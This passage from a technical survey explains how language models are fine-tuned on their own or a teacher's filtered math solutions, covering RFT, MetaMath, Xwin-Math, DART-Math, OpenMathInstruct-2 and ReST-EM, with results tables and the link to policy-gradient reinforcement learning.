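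They also counted the solutions in the five-model pool that came from only one model. Each of the four smaller models was the only source of around 15% of the pool, while LLaMA-33B was the only source of 6.5%. Adding LLaMA-33B's samples therefore made little difference to the smaller models.

A model may learn more from its own correct solutions than from a teacher's. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B, an open model, on them. They then ran RFT on the same problems, keeping up to four of the student's own correct solutions to each. This worked as well as doubling the number of problems and solutions from the closed models. Even with one solution per problem, training on the student's solutions beat training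 on the teachers' by more than a point. Like Singh and colleagues, Setlur and colleagues attributed this to familiar wording, and they confirmed that the base model assigned higher probability to the student's solutions. However, the student had trained on the closed models' solutions before it wrote its own, so this is not evidence that it could have done as well without them.

The meaning of RFT has since become looser. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as sampling from a teacher model such as GPT-4 and discarding the wrong answers. A later paper that reports using RFT may therefore have relied on a closed model throughout.

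### Scaling trends and cost

Yuan and colleagues also looked for predictors of GSM8K accuracy. The best they found was pretraining loss, a model's average loss per token on its pretraining text. Across the GPT-3, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models, accuracy rose roughly linearly as the loss fell. Model size alone was a weaker predictor. After SFT, LLaMA-13B scored 43.0%, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 34.0%.

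Better base models gained less from fine-tuning. SFT added 25 points to LLaMA-7B's prompted score but only 6 points to LLaMA-2-70B's, which was already 56.8%.

Accuracy followed a similar pattern as the amount of human-written data grew. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on fractions of the training set, from 1/32 up to the whole. Each doubling of the data added a roughly constant number of points to a model's accuracy. The last doubling, from half the training set to all of it, added 5.0 points for LLaMA-7B and 2.2 for LLaMA-2-70B. Fine-tuning on a small amount of data could lower a strong model's accuracy. With 1/16 of the set, about 470 problems, LLaMA-2-70B scored 52.8%, four points below its score when prompted with eight examples.

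Sampling more solutions improved the models less than adding human-written problems. With three samples per question, RFT beat SFT by at least about 2 points on all four smaller models. Going from 3 to 100 samples added another 2 to 4 points. Yuan and colleagues expected this because a model learns less from a new solution to an old question than from a new question. Grade-school problems can also be solved in only a limited number of ways, and finding the rarer ones takes exponentially more samples.

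RFT takes far less compute than pretraining. Meta used about 82,000 GPU-hours to pretrain LLaMA-7B. Sampling 100 solutions to every training question with this model took 10 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning it on the five-model pool took 9. Sampling from the two 13B models took about 100 GPU-hours each, so generating the four-model pool took under 0.3% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain LLaMA-7B. RFT needs roughly a ten-thousandth as many arithmetic operations as pretraining.

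Yuan and colleagues nevertheless argued that developers should put pretraining first, because RFT soon reaches its limit and a better base model should help with other tasks as well. However, pretraining LLaMA-2-7B took twice as much computation as pretraining LLaMA-7B, and after RFT on the five-model pool, LLaMA-2-7B scored only 2.1 points higher.

Although the paper's title refers to a "scaling relationship", these findings are trends read off plots. Yuan and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the score from loss or data. They said this was because many of their numbers were estimates and the models differed in their prompts and fine-tuning settings. The pretraining losses are also not strictly comparable, because they came from different texts that were tokenized differently. The straight lines cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

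### Right answers by wrong steps

The problem with solution F also occurs in the real data. In one GSM8K question, a German class has 8 students and 8 more sign up. A quarter of the newcomers drop out and then 2 more people leave, leaving 12. After several further changes, the answer is 19. Yuan and colleagues printed three solutions that had passed their filter. One subtracts a quarter of all 16 students and omits the 2 who left, which also gives 12. Another gets 10 instead of 12, but later reaches the right total by adding the same 10 students a second time. The arithmetic in both is correct. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless described the filtered solutions as similar in quality to the human-written ones.

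Several groups have measured how often this happens by having people read solutions with correct final answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, checked 200 GSM8K solutions from each version of a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, reports a smaller check on MATH. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics read solutions by 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Some of the problems came from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, two harder sets that contain olympiad-level questions.

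| Study | Model | Problems | Correct answers with flawed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B after SFT | GSM8K | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B after SFT and training on its own filtered solutions | GSM8K | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B after prompting and training on its own filtered solutions | GSM8K | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* | Minerva 62B | MATH | 8% |
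| Zheng and colleagues | 12 open models | GSM8K | 3.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 12 open models | MATH | 18.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 12 open models | OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 12 open models | Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

The ranges in brackets show how much the human raters disagreed. The lower figure counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found a mistake, and the higher one if either did.

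The model in the second row is closest to RFT, since it learned first from human-written solutions and then from its own correct ones. The extra training reduced wrong answers from 22.3% to 20.2% and left the share of flawed reasoning about the same. The third model had seen only five human-written solutions, in its prompt, and its reasoning was worse. Training on human-written solutions first therefore probably protects RFT from flawed reasoning to some extent. But Uesato and colleagues checked only solutions whose answer had won a majority vote over 96 attempts, and their model was far larger than LLaMA-7B. A rate of flawed reasoning above 10% among LLaMA-7B's samples would not be surprising.

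Flawed reasoning behind correct answers becomes much more common as problems get harder. Minerva's reasoning was flawed in 30% of its correct answers at the hardest level of MATH. The rate was also about 30% when only one attempt in 256 found the correct answer. So if researchers draw more samples to cover hard questions, many of the solutions they gain will reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

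Deduplication probably makes this worse. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts reach the right answer, and 57 of those use one of three sound calculations while the other 3 each make a different mistake. Only 5% of these solutions are flawed, but after step 4 the training set contains three sound solutions and three flawed ones. All the human checks described above used ordinary samples rather than deduplicated ones, so they may well understate the share of flawed solutions in RFT's training data.

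Memorized answers may be another source of flawed solutions. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that jump from invalid steps to the correct result. They had the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. For problems with such a jump, the correct answer was among them 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. They suspect that the model had often seen the answer during pretraining. RFT seems especially prone to this problem, because the model writes new solutions to the same questions it has just trained on.

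Stronger models make these mistakes too. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which a small model had reached the right answer only through bad reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, but 4 of those answers relied on flawed reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. Because the questions were chosen for being prone to this problem, these rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs on ordinary questions.

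An automatic check gave a much higher figure for GSM8K. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) sampled solutions to the training questions from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. A program rejected 34% of the solutions with correct answers because they contained bad arithmetic, contradictory quantities or impossible values such as a negative number of people. RFT's own arithmetic check would have caught some of these. Some of the rejected solutions may be sound, because the program finds contradictions by matching simple phrases and a reasoning model often tries one value and later corrects it. Zhang's manual audit put wrongful rejections at only 2% to 4%, but that is hard to reconcile with the 3.5% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues' experts found to be flawed on the same benchmark.

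### Whether flawed solutions do harm

RFT raised test scores despite the flawed solutions, and Ho and colleagues had seen no clear benefit from removing them. But Setlur and colleagues found that flawed solutions can do harm. They kept the number of problems fixed and increased the number of the student's own solutions with correct answers from 10,000 to 50,000. The gains levelled off, and on GSM8K the model eventually got worse. They suspected that the model was learning to associate useless or wrong steps with the correct steps that happened to follow them.

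To test this, they inserted steps that usually lead to a wrong answer into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the SFT model that had produced them. Because the experiment deliberately exaggerated the problem, it shows that flawed steps can cause harm, but not how much they cause at their natural rate. It also suggests a second possible reason why LLaMA-7B stopped improving after 12 samples per question. Besides running out of new approaches, the model may have been training on a growing number of flawed solutions.

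The damage may build up over repeated rounds. Zhang ran five rounds of sampling and training on a model that started at 80.5% on GSM8K. Filtering by answer alone raised the score to 86.6% after three rounds, but it fell to 85.8% after five, while the stricter filter brought the model to 91.0%. The stricter filter seems worth using even if it throws away some sound solutions.

Language models can judge the steps, but not very reliably. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that even GPT-4o did poorly at spotting flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Developers use them anyway. The training of *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical tasks, includes an RFT stage in which a language model scores the reasoning. That stage also favors questions on which the model's attempts agree, since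 a lucky guess is less likely to recur.

RFT, which Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call a standard method for training software agents, also discards the good steps in failed attempts. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, they kept the failed attempts and had a language model mark the wrong steps. Those steps stayed in the text but added nothing to the loss, so the student could learn how to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, discarding failed attempts improved the score by 2.4 points, while keeping them with the wrong steps marked improved it by 3.7.

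A related weakness is that easy questions supply most of the correct solutions. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) sample in stages, for instance 2 attempts at every question, then 10 at those still unsolved, then 100 at any that remain. This brings more hard questions into the training set, but correct answers to hard questions are the most likely to rest on bad reasoning. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, can catch such cases.

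## Larger synthetic training sets, late 2023 to 2024

GSM8K and MATH together contain about 15,000 training questions, and by the autumn of 2023 researchers had trained open models on all of them. Experiments with rejection-sampling fine-tuning had shown that adding more solutions to the same questions soon brings diminishing returns. Developers who wanted more data could collect solutions from a better model, reword the questions, have a model invent new ones, or concentrate on the hard ones. Over the next year or so, several groups tried each approach, and their training sets grew from tens of thousands of examples to 14 million.

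Collecting more solutions still worked if there were enough of them and the model writing them was good. In *OpenMathInstruct-1*, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) used the open model Mixtral to build a set of 1.8 million solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training questions, with code doing the calculations. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on part of this set scored 84.6% on GSM8K and 50.7% on MATH, about as well as the best models trained on text from GPT models.

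### Rewriting the questions: MetaMath

In *MetaMath*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) kept the facts of each question but changed what the solver had to find. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the new questions and all the solutions, so the method is also distillation from a closed teacher. In one GSM8K question, James buys five 4-pound packs of beef at $5.50 a pound, and the solver must find what he paid, which is $110. Yu and colleagues derived three kinds of question from this one.

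- A rephrased question asks for the total amount James paid when he purchased the 5 packs. The answer is still 110.
- A self-verification question says that James buys x packs and paid 110 dollars, and asks for x.
- A FOBAR question (short for forward-backward reasoning) also replaces the 5 with x but still asks what James paid. It then adds that the answer to this is 110, and asks for x.

The last two are backward questions, because the solver starts from the result. Each pack costs 4 × 5.50 = 22 dollars, so 22x = 110 and x = 5. All three kinds of question have a known answer, so a program can still discard wrong solutions. This filter also removes most rephrasings that accidentally changed the question's meaning. Such rephrasings were probably rare, since GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 76.3% of the rephrased questions correctly, compared with 80.7% of the originals.

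After training on the full set of 395,000 examples, LLaMA-2-7B scored 66.5% on GSM8K and 19.8% on MATH. Yu and colleagues also trained the same model on parts of the GSM8K data to see where the gain came from.

| Training data | Examples | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| human-written solutions | 7,473 | 41.6% |
| new solutions to the original questions | 80,000 | 59.6% |
| rephrased questions | 80,000 | 59.7% |
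| both of these | 160,000 | 60.6% |
| both, plus the two kinds of backward question | 240,000 | 64.4% |

Most of the improvement came from GPT-3.5-Turbo's solutions to the original questions, which added 18 points. The rewritten questions added about 5 more. Training on 7,473 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct solutions, the same number as in the human-written set, gave 52.2% accuracy. Training on solutions with wrong answers gave 43.6%, slightly more than training on the human-written ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that many steps in the wrong solutions are still right. In one problem, a contestant must eat more than last year's 84 ounces of hamburger, and each hamburger weighs 4 ounces. The solution correctly divides 84 by 4 but gives the result, 21, as the answer instead of 22.

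In the last two rows of the table, the number of examples rises along with their variety, so these rows cannot show which of the two helped. Yu and colleagues separated them by adding 20,000 examples, one kind at a time, to the 80,000 new solutions. More solutions to the original questions added 0.1 points, rephrased questions 0.4, FOBAR questions 2.3 and self-verification questions 2.6. This is fair evidence that backward questions help, but almost no evidence that rephrasing does. The gain rose with how much the new examples differed from the old ones, but that correlation rests on only four data points.

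Adding unlike data did not always help. When Yu and colleagues mixed the 47,000 examples from rejection-sampling fine-tuning into their own set, accuracy fell.

### Inventing questions: Xwin-Math

Rewording questions cannot add a situation or concept that the originals lack, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, asked GPT-4 Turbo for entirely new ones. GPT-4 Turbo read one training question, wrote a similar one, tried to solve it, repaired the question if necessary, and then wrote a full solution. The resulting models are called Xwin-Math.

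In one case, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a question in which Maria has 80 apple trees and 4 fewer cherry trees than a third of that. A third of 80 is not a whole number, so the model changed the 80 to 81, which gives Maria 23 cherry trees and 104 trees in total. New questions of this kind have no answer key, and the procedure has no step for removing wrong solutions.

The synthetic questions were nearly as useful as real ones. With 7,500 training examples, LLaMA-2-7B scored 49.5% on GSM8K using synthetic questions and 50.2% using real ones. On MATH, it scored 7.9% and 8.4%, respectively. Scores with synthetic questions were at most 1.1 points lower at each of the four training set sizes Li and colleagues tried.

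Researchers can keep generating synthetic questions after real ones run out. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on up to 960,000 synthetic examples for GSM8K and 480,000 for MATH, and the resulting model, Xwin-Math, reached 82.6% and 40.6%. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points on GSM8K and 5.5 on MATH. Xwin-Math passed 80% on GSM8K with about as many problems as Cobbe and colleagues had thought a model 25 times larger would need, though its base model was much newer.

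Li and colleagues compared their method, which generates new questions, with MetaMath's rewriting, with changing a question's numbers or setting, and with adding a constraint to make a question harder. The differences were negligible at 7,500 and 30,000 examples, but in larger sets, new questions and added constraints did best.

The choice of seed questions mattered more. Li and colleagues tested 70-billion-parameter models on a 33-problem Hungarian school-leaving exam. A model trained on 480,000 GSM8K-style examples scored 22%, and one trained on the same number of MATH-style examples scored 59%. A model trained on an equal mixture of the two scored 65%, close to GPT-4's 68%.

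### Present but unreliable

The title of the Xwin-Math paper refers to what LLaMA-2-7B could do after training on just 7,500 examples. The model found the right answer at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) for 97.7% of GSM8K questions and 72.0% of MATH questions, but with a single attempt it scored only 49.5% and 7.9%. As the training set grew, the share of attempts that were correct rose steeply, while pass@256 hardly changed. Li and colleagues concluded that the model already had the ability and that more data mainly made it reliable.

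They also estimated the model's accuracy on a single step. If a solution has $s$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $a$, independently of the others, it gets the whole solution right with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = a^s.$$

On GSM8K, the estimate of $a$, the accuracy per step, rose from 78.9% with 7,500 examples to 94.2% with 960,000. This raises the implied chance of solving a four-step problem from 39% to 79%, and that of solving an eight-step problem from 15% to 62%, so modest gains per step can produce large gains in the score.

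The high pass@256 scores are weaker evidence of ability than they seem. On GSM8K, a score of 97.7% leaves almost no room for improvement, so a flat curve there is unsurprising. On MATH, a question counts as solved if at least one of 256 attempts reaches the right answer, and when correct answers are that rare, they often come from flawed reasoning, as they did with Minerva.

Accuracy on the longest problems was lower than the formula predicts. Li and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few of them. When they resampled it to include more long solutions, accuracy improved on hard problems and stayed the same on easy ones.

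### More attempts at hard questions: DART-Math

Plain rejection sampling inherently produces this kind of imbalance. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of two questions, and solves one 90% of the time and the other 5% of the time. On average, it produces nine correct solutions to the easy question and 0.5 to the hard one, an 18-fold difference in the training set. The probability that it produces no correct solution to the hard question is 0.95^10, or about 60%. It would need about 180 attempts, on average, to collect nine.

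In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in MetaMath's new solutions to the original MATH questions. Level 5, the hardest, is the largest group in the MATH training set, yet 51.1% of its questions had no new solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the new solutions.

To fix this, they kept sampling until each question had enough correct solutions, up to a limit on attempts. They tried two targets. The first was 40 correct solutions for every question. The second was proportional to difficulty, measured as the share of failed attempts, with 192 solutions for the hardest questions and at least one for the easiest. In the example above, the model fails the easy question 10% of the time, so under the second target that question would get about 19 solutions. The model fails the hard question 95% of the time, so it would get about 182, which would take about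 3,600 attempts.

The open model DeepSeekMath-7B-RL wrote all the solutions. Tong and colleagues then compared three sets of about 590,000 examples, all using this model's solutions to the original GSM8K and MATH questions. The table shows the student models' scores on MATH.

| Student | Plain sampling | Equal number per question | More for hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
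| Llama 3 8B | 39.7% | 45.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0% | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.1% | 54.9% | 56.1% |

The two small general-purpose models gained about 7 points from the emphasis on hard questions. Mistral-7B also gained 6 points on OlympiadBench, whose problems were not in the training data. On GSM8K, where most questions are easy, the same emphasis lowered all four models' scores by around a point.

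DeepSeekMath-7B, which was already pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, barely improved on MATH. Tong and colleagues suggest that it would gain little from more solutions to these questions and that new questions would help it more.

Hard questions need many solutions. Ensuring that each had at least one in the plain set did little to raise the MATH score. One solution was often enough for easy questions. In small training sets that favoured hard questions, ensuring that every easy question had at least one solution raised the GSM8K score by about 8 points.

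All this took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on one A100 GPU, and only about one attempt in 250 ended up in a training set of this size. The comparison with plain sampling therefore matches the number of training examples but not the computing needed to produce them. Tong and colleagues reply that a dataset has to be made only once and that a lower target would have needed much less computing. Scores rose even though they kept any solution with the right answer, including those with flawed reasoning, which are most common on hard questions.

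### A cheap sampler or a strong one

If attempts are expensive, a small model can make more of them for the same money. Generating a token takes about $2P$ arithmetic operations for a model with $P$ parameters. At equal compute, and with solutions of equal length, a weak model can therefore write

$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}} \, S_{\text{strong}}$$

solutions per question. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, applied this to two open Google models, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. They compared 3 solutions per question from the small model with 1 from the large one, and 30 with 10.

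On MATH, with the smaller budget, the 9B model solved 11% more of the training questions than the 27B model and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per question. The share of its correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning was also higher, by about 7 percentage points. Bansal and colleagues then trained three students on each set. All three scored higher on MATH when trained on the 9B model's solutions, by 2% to 6% in relative terms. Even the 27B model scored higher after training on the smaller model's solutions than on its own. Students trained on the 9B model's solutions used flawed reasoning no more often than those trained on the 27B model's.

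The advantage came from the number of attempts. When each model wrote one solution per question, the 27B model's data was better. It was also slightly better without an answer key to filter out mistakes, because more than 65% of each model's solutions were wrong.

Bansal and colleagues found larger gains when they compared closed models at equal cost. One solution from Gemini 1.5 Pro cost as much as 35 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and students trained on Flash's solutions did 11% to 32% better, in relative terms, than those trained on Pro's. But Pro had only one attempt at each question and solved 61.1% of them, compared with 81% for Flash. With a larger budget, Pro would have solved many of the rest, so the result applies mainly to developers on small budgets.

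### Comparisons at equal size: OpenMathInstruct-2

*OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) reports the most careful set of comparisons. The student was always the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 6,500 MATH questions and tested on a separate 1,000. Each score is an average over four training runs.

**Number of questions.** With the training set fixed at 256,000 examples, going from 1,000 different questions to 6,500 raised accuracy by 10.5 points.

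Llama 3.1 405B, the main teacher, normally writes long solutions with a heading for each step. Toshniwal and colleagues used examples in the prompt to get plainer solutions, which cut the average length from 331 to 237 tokens. Students trained on the same questions, with the same number of solutions per question, reached 44.5% accuracy with the plainer solutions and 40.6% with the original format.

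With the number of solutions matched in the same way, solutions from the 405B teacher gave 37.9%, and solutions from the student's own base model gave 30.1%. This is consistent with the results of Bansal and colleagues, who let the model that needed less compute write more solutions. Toshniwal and colleagues thought that comparison less relevant, because generating the data happens only once and takes a small part of a model's total budget.

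Language-model judges and a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) flagged 6% to 12% of the teacher's correct-answer solutions as flawed, but removing them did not help. The filters were imprecise, as only about 60% of a sample of 20 flagged solutions were actually flawed. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore also tried adding bad examples deliberately. In training sets of 256,000 or more examples, the student's performance dropped little or not at all when up to 20% of the solutions had wrong answers. The student still did well when 40% of the solutions belonged to a different question.

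The last two results are hard to reconcile. Toshniwal and colleagues suspect that the small model was the worse teacher because more of its solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, yet the student tolerated much bad data from the large model. Perhaps far more than 20% of the small model's solutions were flawed. Or plausible errors may do more damage than solutions to the wrong question, because the student can hardly learn to imitate the latter. Setlur and colleagues did find harm from flawed steps, but they had trained a small model on its own solutions, so the tolerance may hold only for data from a strong teacher.

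The final dataset has 14 million examples and about 600,000 questions, nearly all of them new. The new questions had no answer key, so the teacher wrote 32 solutions to each and the majority answer was treated as correct. Before training, Toshniwal and colleagues removed about 50,000 of 569,000 new questions because they were paraphrases of test questions from the evaluation benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.8% on MATH after training on the set, compared with 51.9% for Meta's fine-tuned version. The 70B model improved on only some benchmarks.

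### What later developers kept

Generating new questions became routine, but elaborate rules for rewriting existing ones mattered less. Toshniwal and colleagues showed the model five examples, each pairing an original question with a new one, and did not ask for harder problems. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) judges that rewriting widened the range of problems, but that the new problems stayed close to the originals in wording and ideas.

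Developers also continued to filter data where it took little effort. *AceMath* (2024) describes a set of 800,000 examples that includes machine-written questions. Its developers discarded questions longer than 300 words, which are often faulty or unsolvable, and kept solutions only where two models agreed on the final answer. Liu and colleagues sampled unsolved questions in stages, citing DART-Math's finding as the reason.

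Better teachers also continued to help. According to *More Data or Better Data?* (2025), replacing a dataset's original solutions with ones from a reasoning model raised accuracy on MATH by 1.92 points. Developers also used machine-written mathematics well beyond fine-tuning sets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, scored 83.6% on MATH. According to Toshniwal and colleagues, it had been trained on more than a trillion tokens of machine-written mathematics.

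### Which comparisons separate the ingredients

The published scores of these models do not show which kind of data is best, even among models with the same base. The table gives results for Mistral-7B.

| Training data | Solutions written by | Examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath (rewritten questions) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 395,000 | 76.5% | 29.8% |
| Xwin-Math (new questions) | GPT-4 Turbo | 960,000 for GSM8K, 480,000 for MATH | 89.2% | 43.7% |
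| plain sampling on the original questions | DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 590,000 | 82.3% | 38.7% |
| DART-Math (more for hard questions) | DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 585,000 | 81.1% | 45.5% |

Plain sampling on the original questions beats MetaMath by 9 points on MATH, but it also used a different teacher and more examples. Xwin-Math's lead over MetaMath is confounded in the same way. *WizardMath* (2023), whose method is called Reinforced Evol-Instruct, had a language model rewrite existing questions into new ones. It used only about 96,000 examples by Tong and colleagues' count, but it added reinforcement learning, so its scores do not measure the value of its questions alone. Xwin-Math's growth curve does not separate the effect of new questions from that of new solutions, because each new question came with a new solution.

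The last two rows of the table are the only pair that differ in just one respect, the share of hard questions, if we ignore the compute used for sampling. Toshniwal and colleagues separately tested the effects of the number of questions, the format and the teacher, and MetaMath's test with 20,000 added examples isolated the effect of the kind of question. Li and colleagues' small sets show that invented questions can replace real ones. Bansal and colleagues held compute constant but let quality and quantity vary together, so their result helps in deciding how to use a fixed compute budget but does not show that a weak model's solutions are better.

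In these controlled tests, a small general-purpose model gained most from more varied questions, a stronger teacher and more solutions to hard problems, each of which added roughly 7 to 10 points on MATH. Nobody tested all three together, so the gains may overlap.

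## Repeated rounds of sampling and the link to reinforcement learning, from late 2023

A model trained on its own correct solutions can usually solve a few more training questions than before, so it can generate a better training set for a second round. STaR repeated this process in 2022, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) stopped after one round. In December 2023, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to repeated rounds, with random sampling and much larger models. They named their method ReST-EM after Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), an earlier method, and expectation-maximization, a statistical algorithm.

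### The ReST-EM loop

On MATH, each round has four steps.

1. The current model writes 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training questions at a temperature of 0.7. In the first round this is the base model, prompted with a few worked examples.
2. A program discards solutions with wrong answers and keeps at most 10 correct ones per question, so that easy questions do not crowd out hard ones.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original base model on these solutions.
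4. The fine-tuned model writes the solutions for the next round.

Restarting from the base model in each round protects the model's other skills. In a test on programming problems, continuing from the previous round's model instead gave similar scores on the training task but clearly lower scores on HumanEval, which was not part of the training.

Singh and colleagues described RFT as a single round of their ReST-EM loop, although RFT also trains on human-written solutions, which ReST-EM leaves out. They did not use STaR's answer hints, which had led to more faulty reasoning in preliminary experiments.

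### The derivation

Expectation-maximization fits a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the solution that leads to a correct answer. For a question $x$, let $R(s)$ be 1 if solution $s$ ends in the correct answer and 0 if it does not. The model's chance of success is the sum of $p_\theta(s \mid x)$ over all correct solutions, which are far too many to list. The algorithm therefore works with a lower bound. For any distribution $q$ over correct solutions,

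$$\log \sum_s R(s)\, p_\theta(s \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_s q(s) \log \frac{R(s)\, p_\theta(s \mid x)}{q(s)}.$$

The expectation step holds the model fixed and chooses the $q$ that makes the bound as high as possible. This $q$ is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. If the model writes correct solution A with probability 0.3, correct solution B with 0.1 and wrong solutions with 0.6, then $q$ gives 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B. Sampling solutions from the model and discarding the wrong ones produces draws from exactly this distribution.

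The maximization step holds $q$ fixed and adjusts the weights to raise $\sum_s q(s) \log p_\theta(s \mid x)$, which is supervised fine-tuning on the filtered solutions. *BRiTE* (2025) traces STaR and RFT to the same algorithm.

If both steps were exact, no round would lower the bound. With 32 samples per question and a cap of 10, this guarantee is only approximate, and it applies only to the training questions.

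### Results with PaLM 2

ReST-EM raised accuracy on the MATH test by 5.94 points for PaLM 2-S and by 6.34 points for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Singh and colleagues concluded that bigger models gain more. Yuan and colleagues had found the opposite with RFT, where LLaMA-33B gained nothing from its own samples.

A difference of 0.4 points on MATH is about 20 questions out of 5,000, so it is weak evidence that gains grow with model size. It is better evidence that gains need not shrink, because the larger model started from a higher score. The results probably differ from RFT's partly because ReST-EM never trains on human-written solutions, which LLaMA-33B had apparently memorised. MATH also leaves more room to improve than GSM8K.

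Most of the improvement came in the first round. PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per question gave 40.3%, so running more rounds was somewhat better than sampling more at the start. Accuracy on the training questions rose steadily with each round while test accuracy levelled off, a sign of overfitting. On APPS, which has only 2,342 training problems, test accuracy fell in the second round.

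Singh and colleagues compared equal numbers of model-written and human-written solutions, one for each of about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved, and training on the model-written ones gave the higher score. PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions. PaLM 2-L kept its general reasoning ability after training, with no major loss on any task in BIG-Bench Hard.

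PaLM 2 is a closed model, so these experiments show a developer improving its own system. The owner of an open model can run the same loop.

### Fine-tuning as a policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest method is the policy gradient, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected score fastest. With a score of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, this is the gradient that STaR approximates. Researchers estimate it by averaging over solutions drawn from the current model. If 2 of 8 solutions are correct, the estimate is one eighth of the sum of the gradients for those two solutions, and fine-tuning on them moves the weights in the same direction. A step of fine-tuning on fresh correct solutions is therefore a step of reinforcement learning with a score of 0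 or 1. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the policy gradient with the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which averages over a fixed set of expert solutions instead of the model's own.

The equality depends on how training weights the questions. Suppose the model solves one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If every correct solution counts equally, the easy question gets nine times as much weight. Researchers could instead keep sampling until each question has a correct solution, and give each question the same total weight. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that this raises the average logarithm of the chance of success. The easy question's gradient becomes 1.1 times what it is under the plain policy gradient, and the hard one's becomes 10 times. The paper leaves open whether the logarithm can be rigorously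 justified in reinforcement learning, but DART-Math's results suggest that extra weight on hard questions can help.

### Stale samples

The equality also requires samples from the current model. RFT draws all its samples before training starts, so after the first update they come from an out-of-date model. Training then moves the model towards a fixed target, which *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) identifies as the sampling model's distribution with the wrong solutions filtered out. In the earlier example, that target is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. A correct solution C that the sampling model never generated is not in the training set, even if the improved model could now generate it.

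Researchers can take new samples after every update, which is slow, or correct the old ones. The correction, called importance sampling, multiplies each solution's contribution by

$$\rho = \frac{p_\theta(s \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(s \mid x)},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote it. A solution that has become 1.5 times as likely counts 1.5 times as much. The ratio can become very large when the two models drift apart, so most algorithms compute it for each token and clip it to a narrow range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token in a correct solution has become more than 1.2 times as likely, it no longer affects the update.

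### Negative weights and GRPO

Filtering gives wrong solutions a weight of 0. Reinforcement learning can also give them a negative weight, which makes them less likely. The usual way is to subtract a number $b$, called a baseline, from every score, so that correct solutions get $1-b$ and wrong ones get $-b$. On average this does not change the direction of the update. Because $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$ and the probabilities always sum to 1, the extra term averages to zero over solutions drawn from the model:

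$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_\theta}\big[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s \mid x) \big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_s p_\theta(s \mid x) = 0.$$

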